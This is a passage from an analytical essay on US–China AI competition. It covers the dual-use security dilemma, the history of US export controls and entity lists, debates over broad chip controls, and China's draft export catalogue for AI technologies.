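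Armed forces outside China also buy commercial AI. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Those companies dealt with the military openly and directly, but most of the Chinese cases do not establish that DeepSeek or Alibaba did. A PLA unit's use of a commercial model is therefore not enough to show that China has a distinctive system.

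The more telling difference would be what happens when a company refuses military work. An American firm can decline a military contract and argue its case in public or in court. The published Chinese cases include tenders, visits and sales, but no developer that refused the PLA, so it is unclear from them whether one could.

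## Whether outsiders can separate civil from military AI, and export controls

US officials deciding whether to let a Chinese AI company buy advanced chips usually cannot find out if it works for the PLA. The company may have secret military customers or take one on later. International relations scholars have a theory about how governments behave under this kind of uncertainty, and the history of US export controls partly tests it.

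### The dual-use security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's effort to protect itself makes another state less safe. If a country buys tanks to guard its border, its neighbour sees tanks that could cross the border and buys some too. Both may end up less secure, even if neither wanted a war.

When a technology has both civilian and military uses, a state may not know whether a rival is building a weapon. A new data centre could serve online shoppers, a missile laboratory or both. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, uses "distinguishability" for how easily a state can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. When distinguishability is low, an aggressive state can pass off military work as civilian, and a peaceful state cannot convincingly show that its work is harmless. A nervous rival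 may then treat all of the work as military and either speed up its own research or try to slow the other side's. The other side sees this as hostile and responds in kind.

AI is hard to classify as civil or military, partly for technical reasons. Its main inputs are data, algorithms and computing power, which serve almost any purpose, whereas a nuclear programme needs uranium. More capable general models are also easier to adapt from one use to another. These technical reasons do not fully explain the difficulty, however. Kot points out that Taiwan's long dominance in advanced chips has troubled the United States less than China's technological rise.

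Kot therefore treats distinguishability as partly a property of a country's political economy, based on how closely civilian and military industry work together and how far private companies are subordinate to the state. Signs of low distinguishability include a national fusion strategy, former arms makers that sell to civilians, and Party organizations inside companies.

A small state shareholding can also make it harder for outsiders to separate civil from military AI. China's internet regulator used a 1% stake in the main Chinese unit of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to put an official on the board, reportedly with a veto over some content decisions. This makes it harder for a foreign government to rule out that the PLA gets ByteDance's algorithms, though it does not show that the PLA gets them.

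Kot predicts that US export controls will tighten as Americans come to see either connection as closer, and uses the strictness of the controls to measure how threatened the United States feels.

### How US controls changed

The table combines Kot's account of US policy with the changes in China's economy and in relations between the two countries.

| Period | Civilian and military industry in China | Relations with the US | US export controls |
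|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1950s to 1971 | Planned economy geared to defence | Hostile | Total embargo |
| 1971 to 1989 | Arms makers turn to civilian goods | Shared enemy in the Soviet Union | Much looser, with some arms sales |
| 1989 to 2018 | Arms makers in civilian markets; the PLA seeks civilian technology | Growing trade and growing military suspicion | Arms embargo, but most dual-use sales to civilians allowed |
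| From 2019 | Fusion as a national strategy | Open rivalry | Long company lists, then country-wide limits on advanced chips |

In the 1980s the distinction between civilian and military use hardly mattered, because the United States wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Washington sold the PLA torpedoes and artillery-locating radar. It stopped arms sales after the PLA's crackdown on protesters in June 1989, but American companies still wanted to sell computers to Chinese businesses.

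US officials responded by judging each sale by its user and purpose. From 1996, Chinese civilians could buy American computers without a licence at up to three and a half times the performance limit for military users. A 2007 rule extended this principle to exports in general. Officials would normally approve exports for civilian use and refuse those that would make a "direct and significant contribution" to China's military capabilities. In practice, this let most goods through. In 2020, about $22.6 billion of US exports to China involved dual-use technology under export controls, and 97.9% of it went without a licence.

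The policy then changed, as the Commerce Department's Entity List shows. The list names foreign organizations that need a licence for American technology, and the department created it in 1997 to keep technology out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The number of Chinese entries grew slowly until May 2019, when the department added the telecommunications company Huawei. It then grew almost sixfold, to 1,065 in April 2025. Kot sorted the official reasons for listing with the help of a language model and found that entries listed for military use in China rose from 132 to 712.

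In October 2022 the department went further and required licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to anyone in China. According to two export-control specialists quoted by Kot, the rule was based on the view that China's ability to make such chips was a security risk "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". An update in October 2023 referred explicitly to military-civil fusion.

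### What end-user rules can catch

Three types of export rule rely on the distinction between civil and military to different degrees:

- A company list restricts sales to named buyers, so officials must first work out who is connected to the military.
- An end-use rule restricts sales for certain purposes, so the seller must know or suspect what the buyer will do.
- A country-wide rule restricts a product for every buyer in a country, so nobody has to draw the distinction.

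Suppose the imaginary Hangzhou company orders American AI chips to train its traffic-camera software. The seller checks that the company isn't on the Entity List and asks what the chips are for, and the company answers truthfully. A year later, the company wins an army contract and uses the same chips to train a version of the software for drones. To notice the change, an American official would have to see the company's military contracts, many of which are secret. A country-wide rule would have stopped the sale, but it would also stop a hospital from buying the same chips.

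Blacklisted buyers can also go through other companies, as Northwestern Polytechnical University did when it bought Nvidia chips from a little-known dealer. Blacklisting the dealer might stop the next order, but someone can set up a new dealer faster than officials can investigate one.

*Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls*, a 2023 chapter by the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, described fusion as a "unique challenge" to export controls. The commission recommended hearings on merging the licensing systems for dual-use goods and arms, partly to improve enforcement against particular end users in countries where company ownership is hard to trace. It also pointed out that international control regimes mainly try to stop the spread of existing military technology, which does little to prevent the development of new kinds.

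The Commerce Department tried to close the ownership gap with a rule issued on 29 September 2025. Cui explains in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that the rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organizations together held at least 50%. The department suspended it that November for one year as part of a trade truce. Even in force, the rule would not cover the Hangzhou company, because its connection to the army is through a contract, not a shareholding.

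Lists can also include the wrong companies. The smartphone maker Xiaomi sued after the Defense Department listed it as a Chinese military company, and the department removed it from the list. Kot notes that some analysts thought the department wanted to avoid revealing classified intelligence in court, so the removal does not show whether the original decision was right.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, country-wide controls on chips had helped to keep the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese companies were finding workarounds.

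### Whether fusion or the slogan made the difference

Some of this history fits Kot's argument badly. China's economy was at its most militarized between 1969 and 1971, when the government was spending heavily on arms factories in the mountainous interior. Civilian and military industry were probably as hard to separate then as they have ever been, yet President Nixon lifted the embargo on non-strategic goods in 1971. Having a common enemy in the Soviet Union evidently mattered more to the United States than the difficulty of separating the two.

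The 1990s and 2000s also fit Kot's argument poorly. Arms makers were moving into civilian markets and the PLA was looking for civilian technology, which by Kot's criteria should have made the two sectors harder to tell apart. Yet US controls became looser. Kot explains this by arguing that Chinese business seemed to be growing more independent of the state, and that Americans wrongly expected this to continue. That is plausible, but it means that American beliefs about China drove the policy more than the actual degree of integration did.

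Events since 2019 cannot show whether the difficulty of telling China's civil and military sectors apart led to tighter export controls, because fusion, military rivalry and a trade war all intensified together. Kot acknowledges that hostility might have caused both the tighter controls and the belief that the sectors are inseparable. A good test would compare two equally hostile periods that differed only in how easily outsiders could tell the sectors apart, but Kot doubts that such a pair exists. The Huawei decision is also ambiguous evidence, since the official reason was mainly that the company had violated sanctions on Iran.

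There is some evidence that US officials were reacting to more than a slogan. Kot found the phrase "military-civil fusion" in the justifications for 175 Chinese entries on the Entity List, about one in six, and "military modernization" in at least 471. The civil and military sectors were also hard to tell apart before the slogan appeared. In 2005, two years before the Party adopted the word "fusion", a research institute of the defence conglomerate CETC formed a joint venture with Harris, an American defence contractor. The venture reportedly made communications equipment, including military-grade field switches, for Chinese and Russian customers.

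Other evidence suggests that outsiders read too much into the policy. Official Chinese sources indicate that fewer than 3.5% of the relevant civilian enterprises took part in military development and production in 2016, a year after Xi made fusion a national strategy. Kot also cites Tai Ming Cheung's finding that public and private institutions mix more deeply in defence innovation in the United States than in China. The adoption of a national fusion strategy can even be a sign that China's civil and military sectors are still separate.

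These findings are easier to reconcile if the number of Chinese AI companies doing military work is considered separately from whether outsiders can identify them. Most may do no military work, and outsiders may still be unable to identify the ones that do, because ownership is complicated and contracts are secret. Military-civil fusion makes identification harder by giving more companies a reason to take military work, but greater openness about contracts would make it easier even if the policy stayed the same.

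### Why AI might change the PLA slowly

Whether outsiders can separate civil from military AI matters less if commercial AI takes decades to make an army stronger. Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that it probably will, because AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only when people redesign other things around it. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they gave each machine its own motor and changed the layout of the building. Industry began using dynamos in the 1870s, but the full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s.

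Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to affect armies in a similar way. It brings many improvements, from searchlights to radio, most of them modest on their own. It also makes industry more productive, so a country can build more weapons. Britain had 154 aeroplanes at the start of the First World War and was making 30,000 a year by the end. The main effects come late, partly because organizations resist the technology. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

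They mainly argue that armed forces gain an advantage when they can draw on a strong civilian industry in the new technology. They compare Britain with Russia. The Russian military trained scientists, promoted a domestic electrical industry and developed good electric mines, but Russian industry still relied on foreign transformers and measuring instruments and could not replace them when war cut off imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

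Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which need a much narrower set of skills, to check that Russia's armed forces were not simply bad at new technology. Russia had 18 submarines before the war, and the best matched foreign designs, so its navy could adopt a difficult invention. However, this does not establish that the weak electrical industry caused Russia's other problems, because general poverty would also have held back a broad technology more than a narrow one.

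If AI follows the timetable of electricity, its largest military effects may not come until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe expect the most important effects in areas such as logistics, communications and intelligence, more than in any single weapon. They also think a large pool of ordinary AI engineers will matter more than a few star researchers.

China's commercial AI industry is a military asset only to the extent that the PLA is connected to it. When the PLA puts a downloaded model on a military server, it has acquired the technology but has not yet reorganized around it. The evidence so far is broadly consistent with this, since the PLA is most often reported to use AI in warehouses and training.

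The prediction could be wrong for several reasons. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, whereas every dynamo had to be built in a factory. An AI model can also do some of the work of adapting AI to military use, for example by writing code, so an army may need fewer engineers than it did for electricity. Ding and Dafoe themselves cite evidence that new technologies now take less time to bring benefits.

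A single early use of a technology can also be decisive long before the wider transformation is complete. Ding and Dafoe quote an assessment that radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating German submarines in the First World War, when many military uses of electricity were still decades away. AI for cyberattacks could have an effect similarly early. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that one historical case is a limited basis for generalizing.

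Their theory partly supports both sides of the debate over export controls. If AI strengthens an army through the whole economy, controls aimed only at military buyers will miss most of the effect. But if the effect takes decades, there is less reason to accept large economic costs now. Export controls also cannot take away the engineers China already has.

### The argument over broad controls

Supporters of broad controls argue that, because of fusion, any advanced Chinese AI could be put to military use. In 2023 the USCC found that the policy had made "rapid progress in AI for defense applications" by using commercial advances. As US secretary of state, Antony Blinken said there was "really no distinction between private companies and the state" in China. On this view, a company's current customers don't matter, because the state can direct it to serve the military later. The House committees'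 November 2026 report on Chinese models reflects a similar concern.

US officials have also insisted that they are not trying to hold back China's economy. Janet Yellen, then treasury secretary, said the controls were not meant to stifle China's economic and technological modernization. The Commerce Department justified the 2022 rule by saying that the PLA used supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and that advanced chips would improve its planning, logistics and autonomous systems.

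Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai are more sceptical in their 2021 CNAS study of the myths and realities of fusion. They regard the policy as partly an aspiration and warn against responding as if it had already been achieved. Their strongest evidence is the gap they found between the state-owned arms makers and the commercial economy. The USCC partly agreed, describing China's defence industry as inefficient and dominated by state monopolies.

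Critics of blanket controls also point to their economic cost. The analyst Jon Bateman, whom Kot quotes, judged the economic harm of the 2022 rule to be "well out of proportion" to the military concerns Washington cited. In the 1990s another group of US officials argued that if American companies could not sell to China, foreign competitors would, and that the lost sales would eventually weaken the US military because it depended on the same companies. This argument is stronger for ordinary electronics than for the most advanced AI chips, where American companies have few competitors.

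Another reason for caution is that a country-wide ban removes an incentive for Chinese firms to refuse military work. If export controls apply only to listed companies, a firm can keep its access to American technology by staying away from the PLA, but a country-wide ban cuts off that access whatever the firm does. A ban therefore gives up a useful form of pressure if firms can usually refuse military work, but a list offers little protection if the Party can compel them to do it.

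The Chinese government objects to the controls on commercial grounds. According to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025), the commerce ministry said in January 2025 that the Biden administration's new AI rule would severely damage businesses worldwide, including American ones, and promised to protect China's "legitimate rights and interests". The rule sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips and put China in the most restricted tier. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. The ministry could be right about the cost to business even if American fears about the PLA were justified.

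The two governments have taken at least one step that could ease the security dilemma. In September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI, AsiaOne reports. These could help prevent misunderstandings in a crisis, but neither side will learn from them which companies work for the other's military.

### China's own attempt to draw the line

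China's export rules also depend on knowing who will use a technology and for what. Caixin Global (2024) reported that from December 2024 exporters of dual-use goods had to disclose the intended use and the final user. A separate catalogue covers technology. It bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a much longer list, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* reports that AI has been on the restricted list since August 2020, when the additions included technology for personalized recommendations.

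On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and AsiaOne describe how it would treat different kinds of AI:

| Treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Export prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data; core technology of AI agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure or core government affairs |
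| Export restricted | Design technology for some advanced AI chips; AI information processing; voiceprint recognition |
| Outside the controls | Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers; access through websites, apps and programming interfaces |

The commerce ministry said the draft did not target any country and most AI technology would remain freely exportable. One aim of the draft is to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out.

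The prohibited category separates AI agents partly by whom they serve, the same kind of distinction that American officials have found hard to apply to Chinese companies. The ministries evidently think they can apply it, and they are better placed to do so. They can ask a Chinese developer about its government customers and expect an answer, while American officials have to infer who those customers are from procurement notices and company records.

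The line is still hard to draw within a single product. Suppose a defence institute builds an agent on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model. The draft would prohibit exports of the agent's core technology, but the controls would not cover the underlying model, which is already public. Officials would have to decide how much the institute must change before the result counts as defence technology.
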